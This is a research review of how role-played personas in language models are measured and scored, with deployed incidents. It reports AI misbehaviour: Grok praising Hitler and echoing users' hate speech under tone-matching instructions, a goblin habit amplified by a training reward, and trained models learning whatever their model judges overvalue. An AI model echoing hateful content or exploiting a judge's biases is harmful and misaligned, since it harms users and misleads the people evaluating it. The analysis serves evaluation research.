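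Under 4% of the real replies contained a hashtag, and about 12.5% contained an emoji. The models used both much more, especially when they had the earlier posts, and over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. For each emoji or hashtag, Nudo and colleagues also divided the share of simulated replies that contained it by the share of real replies that did. For DeepSeek with earlier posts, this ratio was nearly 20 for the rainbow emoji and up to 10 or 15 for hashtags such as #MAGA. A few political hashtags were slightly less common in the simulated replies than in the real ones.

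With the extra context, the variety of the models' vocabulary came closer to that of real users, and DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched their politics about 95% of the time, up from 45%. But its replies for politically neutral users were neutral only 13% of the time, down from 71%. Some models, most clearly Google's, also became more toxic than the people they were imitating.

Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to training, which they say gives extra weight to politically telling words because these predict the words around them, but they did not test this. They also argue that the prompts were not responsible. However, the richer prompt told the model to let the user's profile guide its tone, priorities and responses, which could encourage it to fit a whole political identity into a reply of at most 100 characters. Giving the model the same 30 posts and asking for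 an ordinary reply would help to separate the two explanations.

An agent simulating a real bank manager should be compared with the manager's own habits. If he writes "I shall" in one letter out of ten and the agent says it in every answer, the ratio is 10. Kendall's tau would not detect this overuse because it compares only rankings, and the agent still correctly ranks first in its use of "I shall".

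### Whether a persona leaves its own mark

Even without a target, researchers can check whether a model's characters differ from one another. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) tested this on a simulated social network. Five open models took turns playing personas from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. Each persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts.

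Roytburg and Ippolito trained a classifier on the words and character sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. Given an unsigned text, it picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, against 2.3% by chance. It identified which of the five models had written the text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas it had not seen in training. GLM-4, for example, often used the phrases "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply".

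The personas do affect what the agents write, but most of the effect seems to be on subject matter. In another test, Roytburg and Ippolito combined each agent's posts, which makes recognition easier, and compared several ways of representing the text. With ordinary word counts, a classifier identified 73% of the personas. With a representation designed to capture only style, it identified 22%, while its accuracy for the underlying model barely changed (80% against 76%). By this standard, a simulated bank manager who mentions his trustees in every answer would be easy to recognise from his subject matter, even if he also used slang such as "no cap".

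The style-only result is still well above chance, and the biographies may have given the models little style to imitate. One biography describes an analyst "passionate about visibility strategies, platform economics, and trust dynamics", which suggests topics but not a writing style. Some models also produced more recognisable characters than others. When Roytburg and Ippolito trained and tested a classifier on one model at a time, it identified the correct persona for 50.8% of Gemma's texts but only 22.3% of Qwen's.

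In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had them debate topics such as the retirement age. They defined a persona's style as how often it made each of 11 kinds of conversational move, regardless of the words it used. Two speakers with the same mixture of moves have a similarity of 1.

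Atif and colleagues conclude that people tend to express similar content in varied styles, while simulated speakers often share a style and vary their content. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than the other two models. Its speakers had an average style similarity of 0.86, higher than people had in a collection of real debates. Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to the human level. The speakers played by Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, varied more in style than people did, with an average similarity of 0.63.

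Content similarity between speakers was below 0.6 for all three models and 0.73 for people, but this result is also less clear than it looks, because the simulated personas belonged to five occupational groups that discussed different topics. When Atif and colleagues compared only conversations on the same topic, GPT-4o and the human debates both scored above 0.75.

The paper's title refers to the personas' values. By a strict criterion, fewer than half of the personas expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, and only 1.9% to 6.4% drifted later. Most errors were therefore failures to adopt the persona, which comparing early and late answers would miss.

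### What counts miss

A word count takes no account of why a speaker used a word. These are constructed answers by the retired bank manager, with what a simple program might make of them:

| Answer | What the program finds | In character? |
|---|---|---|
| "My grandson calls it 'kinda mid'. I should say barely adequate." | Two slang words | Yes |
| "How generous. I am quite overwhelmed." | No slang, positive tone | Yes |
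| "It comes to a few quid a month." | One slang word | Yes |
| "They wrote to me in mid-April." | One slang word | Yes |
| "One should always line the tin before lighting the oven." | No slang | No |

In the first answer he is quoting someone else, and the contrast with his own words makes him more recognisable. In the second he is being ironic, and a dictionary of emotional words would record pleasure where he means the opposite. In a simpler example from Nudo and colleagues, counting words barely distinguishes "I'll vote for X" from "I'll not vote for X".

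Even a formal British man of 70 might well use the slang word "quid". A better word list could label each term with the speakers it suits, although the labels would need regular updating and would still not cover every individual. Counting words can also mistake ordinary language for slang, such as "mid" in "mid-April". Kialy and colleagues found features inside a model that respond more to slang than to literal uses of the same words, so a program that uses context could avoid some of these errors.

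The advice about the oven is the hardest case to detect because its register suits the bank manager, so it would pass every check of style. The formal pronoun "one" might even raise his score. Konnelly and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture whether a remark's meaning is appropriate. A program could compare each answer's meaning with the question's and flag the baking advice as unrelated, but it might also flag a justified digression, such as his story about a client's pension in the 1970s.

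Counts are therefore most useful for deciding which answers a person should read. In a simulation with 10,000 answers, a program can flag the few hundred that contain slang, and a reader can dismiss a false alarm such as "mid-April" in a few seconds. The program would miss the baking advice, so the reader also needs to check a random sample of the answers it did not flag.

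## Scores from human raters and model judges

A program can find slang such as "kinda mid" in a transcript, but a reader has to judge whether an agent playing a bank manager used the phrase as the manager's own or had him quote his grandson. To make different readers' decisions comparable, researchers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each. A person or a model judge then compares the answer with the persona on one criterion and picks a number. A fault that no criterion mentions may not lower the answer's score.

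### Early believability ratings

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small models to play nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. They interviewed these models and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers from 1 to 7 on personality, values, memory of the character's life, avoidance of knowledge the character could not have, and stability over a long interview. They called the average of these five scores "believability". To rate personality, GPT-3.5 listed the character's traits from a profile, then listed the traits shown in the answers, compared the two lists and chose a score.

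The paper's definition of personality includes speaking style and tone, but the judge's prompt covers only "personalities and preferences", so a Beethoven who used slang such as "no cap" could still get full marks. No criterion covers relevance. Role confusion counts against an agent mainly when it reveals modern knowledge, as when Beethoven explains how to sort a list in Python, so a Beethoven who discussed his father in the balanced tone of a chatbot would not break that rule.

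The trained models scored poorly on values. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models' short answers lowered their scores, although they considered short answers closer to real conversation. If they are right, the judge gave the models lower scores for sounding natural.

*SOTOPIA-π*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), rates agents on seven dimensions, including believability, keeping secrets, gaining money and achieving the character's goal. The overall score is the average of these ratings, so if an agent's believability falls from 9 to 2 and nothing else changes, the overall score falls by only one point.

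Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for achieving the goal. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4 then gave the best trained model 5.71 out of 10 for goal achievement, close to the 5.89 it gave agents run by GPT-4 itself. Human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and the GPT-4 agents 5.25, so GPT-4 overrated the former by 1.42 points and the latter by 0.64. A model that learns from a judge's scores can also learn whatever that judge overvalues. The training did have real benefits, though, since human raters also found the model 2.05 points more believable than before.

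*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted this kind of rubric for simulated people with lasting emotions. Its communication criterion includes responsiveness, so an irrelevant answer should lose marks there. Its believability criterion combines natural behaviour with consistency with the persona, so a natural answer that doesn't fit the persona could get the same score as a stilted one that does.

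### Scoring one sentence at a time

Shin and colleagues score each sentence separately to find faults that a single score hides. A program splits the answer into sentences, and GPT-4o rates each one from 1 to 5 on a personality trait. If a sentence gives no information about the trait, they leave it out. For the n sentences that remain, with scores s₁ to s_n, they calculate

accuracy = (1/n) Σ I(s_i is in the target range)

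I is 1 if the score is in the range and 0 if it is not. The ranges are low (1 to 2.33), neutral (2.33 to 3.67) and high (3.67 to 5). The second measure uses the standard deviation (SD) of the scores:

internal consistency = 1 − 2 × SD / (5 − 1)

The third compares repeated answers to the same prompt:

retest consistency = 1 − 2 × (average distance) / (5 − 1)

The distance between two answers is the share of sentences whose scores would have to change for the answers' scores to match, multiplied by the size of that change.

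The method was designed for personality, but Shin and colleagues say it can work for any characteristic that can be put on a scale. Here it is applied to the formality of a constructed answer by the bank manager, who should score in the high range:

| Sentence | Formality |
|---|---|
| "I have read the trustees' letter twice." | 5 |
| "Two per cent is adequate in a quiet year." | 5 |
| "In a bad one it's kinda mid, no cap." | 1 |
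| "I shall ask them for their figures." | 5 |
| "Until then I would rather not say more." | 5 |

A rater who scored the whole answer might give it about 4.2, the average of the five sentence scores, which is in the high range and passes. Scored by sentence, the answer has an accuracy of 4/5 = 0.8. With a standard deviation of 1.6, its internal consistency is only 1 − 2 × 1.6 / 4 = 0.2. If a second attempt had five formal sentences, a fifth of the scores would have to move four points to match the first, a distance of 0.8, and the retest consistency would be 0.6.

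A model can score perfectly on internal consistency, as on line-to-line consistency, while using the wrong voice, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3 Sonnet was supposed to play someone neither emotionally stable nor neurotic. It answered in an assistant's voice, writing that it analyses information "comprehensively to provide well-reasoned outputs". All three of its sentences scored 5 for emotional stability, so its internal consistency was perfect. The same answer would also have had perfect accuracy if the persona had been emotionally stable.

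The method can also hide off-topic content. If the bank manager's third sentence were about preheating the oven, and the scorer rated it as giving no information about the trait, it would be excluded and the other four sentences would earn full marks. In the experiments, this rule excluded between 5% and 16% of GPT-4o's sentences, depending on the task.

Shin and colleagues tested 12 models with 15 personas, which were high, neutral or low on five traits. Each model answered interview questions, wrote an essay and wrote a social media post, with 30 runs per task and persona. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

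| Persona | Interview | Essay | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (such as agreeable) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low (such as disagreeable) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The interview questions probably helped because they name the behaviour, such as getting irritated easily. The high personas are also the socially desirable ones, and Shin and colleagues suggest that post-training favours them. This would explain why a disagreeable persona is harder to maintain, but the low scores for neutral personas may instead come from the scoring method. GPT-4o gives whole-number scores, so only a 3 counts as neutral, while two scores count as high and two as low. A moderate person might also say some outgoing things and some shy ones, and the method would count both as errors.

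Sentence-level accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with whole-answer accuracy. Internal consistency added more new information, since its correlations with the older whole-answer measures were only about 0.4. Among answers of roughly 100 to 300 words, longer ones were not much less faithful to the persona.

To check GPT-4o's scores, six people compared 250 pairs of sentences and chose the one in each pair that showed more of a trait. Their choices agreed well with GPT-4o's scores (Kendall's tau was between 0.67 and 0.76). But GPT-4o had scored the two sentences in every pair differently, so the check shows only that it can usually rank two sentences. It doesn't show that GPT-4o can reliably tell a 3 from a 4, which the results for neutral personas depend on.

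### PersonaArena's simulated scenes

*PersonaArena*, published in May 2026, scores whole scenes. Its developers used a model to turn blog posts into 1,000 personas, replacing names and other private details. About two thirds of the personas are aged 25 to 34, and fewer than 1% are either 12 or under or 55 or over.

A controlling model generates an everyday scene, such as a haircut or a family meal, with two or three supporting characters. The model under test plays the main character, and Qwen3-32B plays the others. After each round, the controlling model checks whether the main character has revealed their background, personality, values, interests and experiences. The scene can end once most of these have appeared.

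Three judges (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2) then rate the scene from 1 to 5 on eight criteria: knowledge, behaviour, emotional expression, personality, immersion, coherence, adaptability and richness of interaction. If their scores for a criterion differ widely, each judge gives reasons and excerpts, and a fourth model sets the score. Otherwise the score is the average of the three ratings.

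No criterion is specifically about manner of speech, and some would suit the bank manager badly because he is supposed to be reserved. Vivid replies score higher on emotional expression, and varied replies score higher on richness of interaction. GPT-5.1 had the highest overall average, at 3.96, and Qwen3-1.7B the lowest, at 3.09.

One persona, Henry Long, is a practical, hesitant supermarket owner choosing between two brands of tyre in a garage waiting room. The developers criticised the literary language of Qwen3-1.7B's Henry, who said that another customer's foot-tapping "fades into the room's calibrated rhythm". GPT-5.1's Henry spoke more plainly but blocked another customer's path and kept demanding his car by a particular time. Qwen3-32B's Henry repeatedly took the same notebook out of his pocket. A low score for behaviour or personality would not show whether the fault was one of register,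 temperament or repetition, as the written comments do.

Four graduate annotators also rated scenes, with at least three rating each one. The judges' combined scores had a correlation of 0.683 with theirs, so they explain less than half of the variation in the human scores. According to the paper, the panel agreed with people better than individual judges did on all eight criteria, but its table shows this for only four. Overall, Qwen3-32B did almost as well by itself (0.669).

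The developers then trained Qwen3-8B on high-scoring scenes, and it overtook GPT-4.1 in *PersonaArena*. It also improved on PersonaGym, an outside test, but still scored below GPT-4.1 both overall (4.09 against 4.28) and on linguistic habits (3.75 against 4.00). On another outside test, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to other tests, but part of it may be specific to these judges, as in *SOTOPIA-π*.

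### What caregivers noticed

In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, ten caregivers and specialists talked to simulated people with Down syndrome and explained what seemed wrong. They often found the content accurate. One said that her stepbrother likes helping with cooking, as the persona claimed to, but that he would never say so and would just jump up and help.

Another participant noticed that every answer consisted of a reply, a reason and a question in return. She thought the persona sounded like a job applicant. Other participants expected something closer to "we hang out" or "yeah, I like gym". This pattern of answering closely resembles the assistant voice and would be easy to miss in a single reply.

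Constant cheerfulness was another common complaint. The developers had added a program that checked each sentence for stereotypes. It detected stereotypes about Down syndrome almost perfectly in testing, but GPT-4 had written most of the examples from 30 seed sentences. A cheerful sentence is not a stereotype by itself, so a sentence-by-sentence check can miss a persona that is always cheerful. Raters need to read several answers together to notice the pattern.

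The participants did not have Down syndrome themselves, and they stressed how much individuals with it differ. Some speak in single words and others are fluent, so an elaborate answer is not always wrong. Still, teachers made a similar complaint about simulated students to Martynova and colleagues (2025), so the criticism is not limited to one group.

### How reliable are model judges?

A judge that cannot recognise a character's voice is unlikely to rate it accurately. In *PersonaEval* (2025), Lingfeng Zhou and colleagues tested whether models and people could identify the speaker in a dialogue. The best model was right about 69% of the time, and people about 91%. Newer models may do better, but many published scores come from judges of that generation or earlier.

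Judges also use the scale differently. In a small comparison in *PersonaArena*, several judges rated three scenes by each of four models. Three of the judges gave these averages:

| Model rated | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.50 | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.50 | 3.92 | 3.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.46 | 3.88 | 4.17 |

DeepSeek-R1 gave all the models similarly high scores. Qwen3-32B ranked itself first, and GPT-4o ranked another OpenAI model first. Three scenes are too few to prove favouritism, but Fu and colleagues cite other evidence that model judges rate their own output more highly. They used judges from three developers to reduce this bias.

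A panel can average out the judges' individual errors, but not a preference they share. If every judge gives higher scores to polite, complete answers, so will the panel. The choice of judges can also change the ranking. *PersonaArena* describes its ranking of four models as stable when the panel changed, but Qwen3-32B fell from second to last with one alternative panel. It also fell to last when a much weaker model settled the disagreements. GPT-4.1 stayed first each time.

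Fu and colleagues' results also depended on the judge. When they gave GPT-4o-mini's characters lasting emotions, two judges rated the characters' emotions more appropriate, and the third rated them slightly less appropriate. Venkit and colleagues' companion scores changed with the evaluator, and Ding and colleagues' judges agreed only moderately on exact scores.

Agreement can look better than it is when faults are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers as out of character, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 answers: the five that both flagged and the 85 that neither did. Raters who flagged 10% at random would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

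kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also take into account how far apart numerical scores are, so a 4 and a 5 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Fu and colleagues report an alpha of up to 0.871 among human raters and 0.825 between human raters and the model judge. Both values are high, but agreement on a believability score does not show whether raters based it on naturalness or on the persona.

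Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a model judge scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and human raters score them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect although the two never agree. Such a judge is acceptable for ranking models, but not for deciding whether an answer passes a fixed threshold.

Blind rating addresses a different source of error, the rater's expectations. Raters should not know which model or method produced an answer, and they should see the answers in random order. Konnelly and colleagues' annotators compared transcripts this way. For register, having some raters describe the speaker before they see the persona can also help. If they describe a young man who spends a lot of time online when the persona is a bank manager, the model has failed to match the persona's register, even if the same raters would have accepted the answer after reading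 his biography.

### Keeping four scores apart

A useful scoring sheet for role-played answers would separate at least four things:

| Score | Question for the rater | A fault | Not a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Would this person speak like this here? | "It's kinda mid, no cap." | Slang he quotes from his grandson |
| Relevance | Does the question or the persona give a reason for this? | A line from a recipe | A story about a client's pension |
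| Persona facts | Does it fit what the prompt says about him? | He has never worked in a bank. | A new detail that contradicts nothing |
| Naturalness | Could someone have said this in conversation? | Every sentence begins with "I shall". | A short or unfinished answer |

The rater should complete one column at a time and copy out the words that caused any low score. A rater irritated by "no cap" is then less likely to lower the score for persona facts as well. If an answer slips into the assistant voice, the rater should lower the register score and write "assistant" beside it, because the remedy differs from the one for slang. Caricature needs a separate check across many answers.

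Here are five invented answers, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Register | Relevance | Persona facts | Naturalness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains slang | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Contains a recipe | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Denies having worked in a bank | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Repeats "I shall" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Slightly weak throughout | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The five answers have the same total, but each of the first four has a different serious fault and the fifth has none. With more criteria, a single low score lowers the average even less. On an eight-part rubric like that of *PersonaArena*, an answer with one score of 1 and seven scores of 5 would average 4.5, higher than the overall average of any model tested there.

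Even within one column, an average can hide a fault. If ten of the bank manager's 100 answers score 1 for register and the rest score 5, the average is still 4.6. A researcher should also report that 10% of the answers failed, so readers can decide whether the simulation is good enough for its purpose.

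## Incidents in deployed systems

When a deployed product starts to talk strangely, the first evidence is usually a complaint. Investigators must then work out what was in the model's prompt, how its developer trained it and how often the fault occurs, whereas a researcher running an experiment chooses the prompt and keeps every answer. Three such investigations each found a different cause: a reward in training, a missing persona prompt, and an instruction to match other people's tone.

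### Goblins from a "Nerdy" personality

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company responded by checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's metaphors and asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A single "goblin" in an answer was harmless, and OpenAI was not yet alarmed.

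The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which answers contained the goblins. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". This personality gave only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high as in all other responses:

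(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

The prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the quirkiness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. OpenAI used its programming agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

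OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The comparison also can't show that the creatures themselves raised the scores. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and a reward for playfulness would favour it for those reasons. The effect on the model would be similar either way, since training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including the goblins.

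### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether it also affected other answers, the company tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might triple from 0.01% to 0.03%. The habit could therefore spread to other answers while most of the mentions remained in Nerdy ones.

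The habit spread partly because the same network writes answers both with and without the nerdy persona, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit stays with the prompt that earned the reward. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised training, where nothing shows that the goblins began as a joke for people who had chosen a nerdy mentor.

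OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised training data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

A role-played character could also show a verbal habit that was rewarded in another setting. For example, a simulated bank manager might call a clause in his pension letter "a little goblin in the small print", though nothing in his persona prompt or the interviewer's questions would explain it. Post-training should generally make slang rarer, but such habits are an exception.

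OpenAI's case for the reward as the cause is observational, as it reports no training run that kept everything except this reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controlled experiment of that kind on small preferences in a model judge. Two judges that preferred different animals, such as sloths and lemurs, scored every answer. The researchers split the reward r into c, the average of the two scores, and s, half the difference between them:

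r = c + αs

If one judge gives 0.8 and the other 0.6, then c is 0.7 and s is 0.1. Setting α to 1 restores the first judge's score of 0.8, and setting it to 0 gives 0.7. Setting α to 0 stopped the preference from passing to the trained model in both set-ups where the researchers tried it, and the model otherwise changed as much as before. The difference between the judges made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, so a slight bias can evidently be enough to pass on a preference. The effect was also fragile. In another set-up, the preference transferred with one wording but not with two others.

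### Three kinds of fix

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. For future models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training examples that contained creature words. Some mentions of creatures, such as frogs, were legitimate, so a filter like this has to be selective or it will also remove good answers about animals and folklore.

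GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction against this to the Codex prompt. The instruction suppresses the habit in Codex but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

### An agent called Paul

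A persona can fail even when the underlying model stays the same. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, David Fraile Navarro investigates Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. Between conversations, the software sent the agent scheduled "heartbeat" messages telling it to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, the agent responded to a routine greeting from the user by referring to Paul as somebody else and denying that it could send messages on Discord. After the user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", the agent seemed to become Paul again.

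The first explanation was that the heartbeats had gradually crowded out the persona. Fraile Navarro tested this by repeating the heartbeats with the persona prompt in place, and also replayed the original conversation word for word. None of the 46 attempts reproduced the fault.

The cause was in the source code, which passed the persona prompt to the model when starting a session but not when resuming one. Recording the requests sent to the model confirmed this. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, losing the material about Paul and the heartbeats. The conversation history was still complete, so the model could read everything Paul had said, but it no longer had an instruction to be Paul.

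Fraile Navarro then ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. The persona prompt was present only on the first turn in 40 sessions, as in the incident, and on every turn in another 20. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the chat channel or replied with the code it used for heartbeats. Failures occurred in 37 of the 40 sessions with the prompt only on the first turn and in none of the 20 with it on every turn. All ten first-turn-only sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so the failure rate could not rise with more heartbeats.

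However, the missing prompt was not enough by itself to make the model treat Paul as someone else. This happened in none of 20 sessions without the prompt when a conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul, replaced the heartbeats. The model could apparently infer its role from the conversation for at least one more turn. Heartbeats are automatic and also contain nothing about Paul, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the problem.

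Restoring the prompt made the agent speak as Paul again on the next turn in all five conversations. A missing prompt could also explain an apparent loss of persona over a long simulation. Researchers can rule this out by checking that the persona prompt reaches the model on every turn.

### Normal replies from the wrong speaker

In the original incident, one correction from the user seemed to fix the problem. When Fraile Navarro repeated that correction in the 37 failed sessions, ordinary conversation resumed in only 13. In one of the other 24, the agent classified the user's message as "a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me".

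Even agents that resumed conversation usually did not return to the Paul persona. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 apparently recovered agents answered as Paul, and the rest answered as Claude, the assistant identity the model tends to return to. All 17 agents that had kept the prompt answered as Paul. These figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names. Under the original scheme, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the conclusion does not depend on the revision.

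A normal reply could hide the change because most messages don't require the agent to say who it is. The original greeting exposed it by including the name Paul, which conflicted with the identity the model had reverted to. In ten sessions without the name in the greeting, no agent referred to Paul as someone else, but all ten said they were Claude when asked. The conversation history probably also helped hide the change, since an agent that can read its earlier exchanges can continue them sensibly whoever it thinks it is.

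The delivery software would have hidden more of the evidence. It removed the heartbeat code from the start and end of replies and discarded any reply with nothing left. Of the 37 faulty replies, it would have discarded nine and delivered the other 28, 19 of them with the code removed. Someone investigating from the user's chat window would have lacked the clearest sign of what had gone wrong.

The equivalent for a simulated bank manager would be an interview that resumes without his persona prompt. His earlier formal answers would still be in the context, so he might continue in formal English and pass a check for slang, yet say he was Claude if the interviewer asked his name. Fraile Navarro did not score register and tested only one model in one software set-up, so it is not known how long a persona's manner of speech would last after the model dropped the persona's identity. Other users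 independently reported the same software fault three months later, and the developers changed the default so that the persona prompt accompanies every turn.

### Grok and the tone of the thread

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts that mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days later, xAI explained the posts in a statement from Grok's account. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted part of the statement on his blog, and the Dutch web page *groks instructies* reproduces a longer version.

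According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours until xAI switched the bot off the next afternoon. xAI looked for the instructions responsible by running ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions. One was to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another was to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the response. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

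xAI said that these lines made Grok put consistency with the earlier posts in a thread above responding responsibly, so that it reinforced whatever views users had already expressed, including hate speech. The company deleted the instructions and tested the system on simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the posts. In an August letter to members of Congress, obtained by the news site Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs added that the incident involved no changes to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

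The timing supports this account, and ablation is the right kind of test. But xAI had an interest in blaming a bug, and its statement includes no figures for how Grok behaved with and without each line. An instruction to match a thread's tone also doesn't explain everything in Grok's replies. Members of Congress had asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the model's training. A faulty prompt doesn't rule that out, because it may have brought out something the model had already learned.

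*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) shows that on 9 July xAI deleted a line from Grok's prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI's statement does not list this line among the old instructions. xAI put a similar line back on 12 July, so it presumably did not think the idea behind it was the cause. Without the public, dated record of the prompt, nobody outside the company could have asked whether it was.

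A researcher who wants lifelike customers in a simulation might well give a model similar instructions, telling it to reply like a human and match the tone of the conversation. If an interviewer then wrote casually, a model playing a bank manager would have a reason to say "kinda mid". The slang would be out of character, but it would not be drift, because the model would be following a prompt that conflicts with its persona.

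### How often Grok copies its users

For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok on X between March and early October 2025 and ran its replies through a program that detects toxic language. The program flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscenity or casual rudeness.

The researchers then read all the flagged replies. Grok had rarely been rude without a cue from the user. Some users had asked it to play a character. One wanted a politician's message about floods in Nepal translated with curse words in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Others had used slang or profanity themselves. One asked why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water, then swore at Grok. Grok's answer began "Yo, chill fam" and gave an ordinary explanation of what heat does to muscle proteins, with swearing that followed the user's own style.

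The count doesn't show how often Grok copies its users, because Migliarini and colleagues read only the replies that the program had flagged. Those would not have included harmless slang or polite replies to users who swore. One of the rude replies they print discusses events of 17 March 2025, well before the July update. It is unclear whether the instructions that xAI later called old were still in normal use then, so the dataset cannot show whether Grok mirrors people without being told to.

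The program also flagged no identity attacks, although the dataset covers 8 July. Moderators may have deleted the worst posts before the researchers collected their data, so the researchers call their rate a conservative lower bound. They also took only a sample of posts, and the sample was smaller than usual in July. Someone using only this dataset could miss the best-known incident of the period.

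### ChatGPT's unexpected swearing

In August 2026, Graham Barlow, an editor at the technology site TechRadar, was chatting with ChatGPT about the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when it used the f-word to describe how awful a character's actions were. He reports in *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that he had written things like "God damn" but had not used the f-word himself. Colleagues told him they had noticed the same thing, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it.

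This is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT sometimes swears before the user does, but not of how often. If ChatGPT gave a billion replies a week and one in a million contained an unexpected swear word, there would be 1,000 such replies a week, enough for several Reddit threads. At a rate of one in a thousand there would be a million, yet a reporter searching for examples might find the same few threads. The reports also don't show that the rate rose that week, since people may have started looking for swearing after hearing about it.

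Barlow does not say which model or personality he used, whether he had custom instructions or whether ChatGPT could draw on his earlier chats. Any of these could matter. In the goblin case, one personality produced only one in 40 responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. If Barlow's colleagues use ChatGPT in similar ways, their experiences might also reflect a shared setting more than a change to the product.

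He suggests that the cause was OpenAI's recent update to its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. It treats avoiding profanity as a guideline that context can override, as when a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contained both the guideline and the pirate example in February 2025, so they cannot explain a sudden change in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in the August update, which concern teenagers, false premises and the model's capabilities and limits, along with a few small edits, and do not mention swearing. The Model Spec also sets out what OpenAI trains its models to do, and publishing a new version does not alter a model that is already in use.

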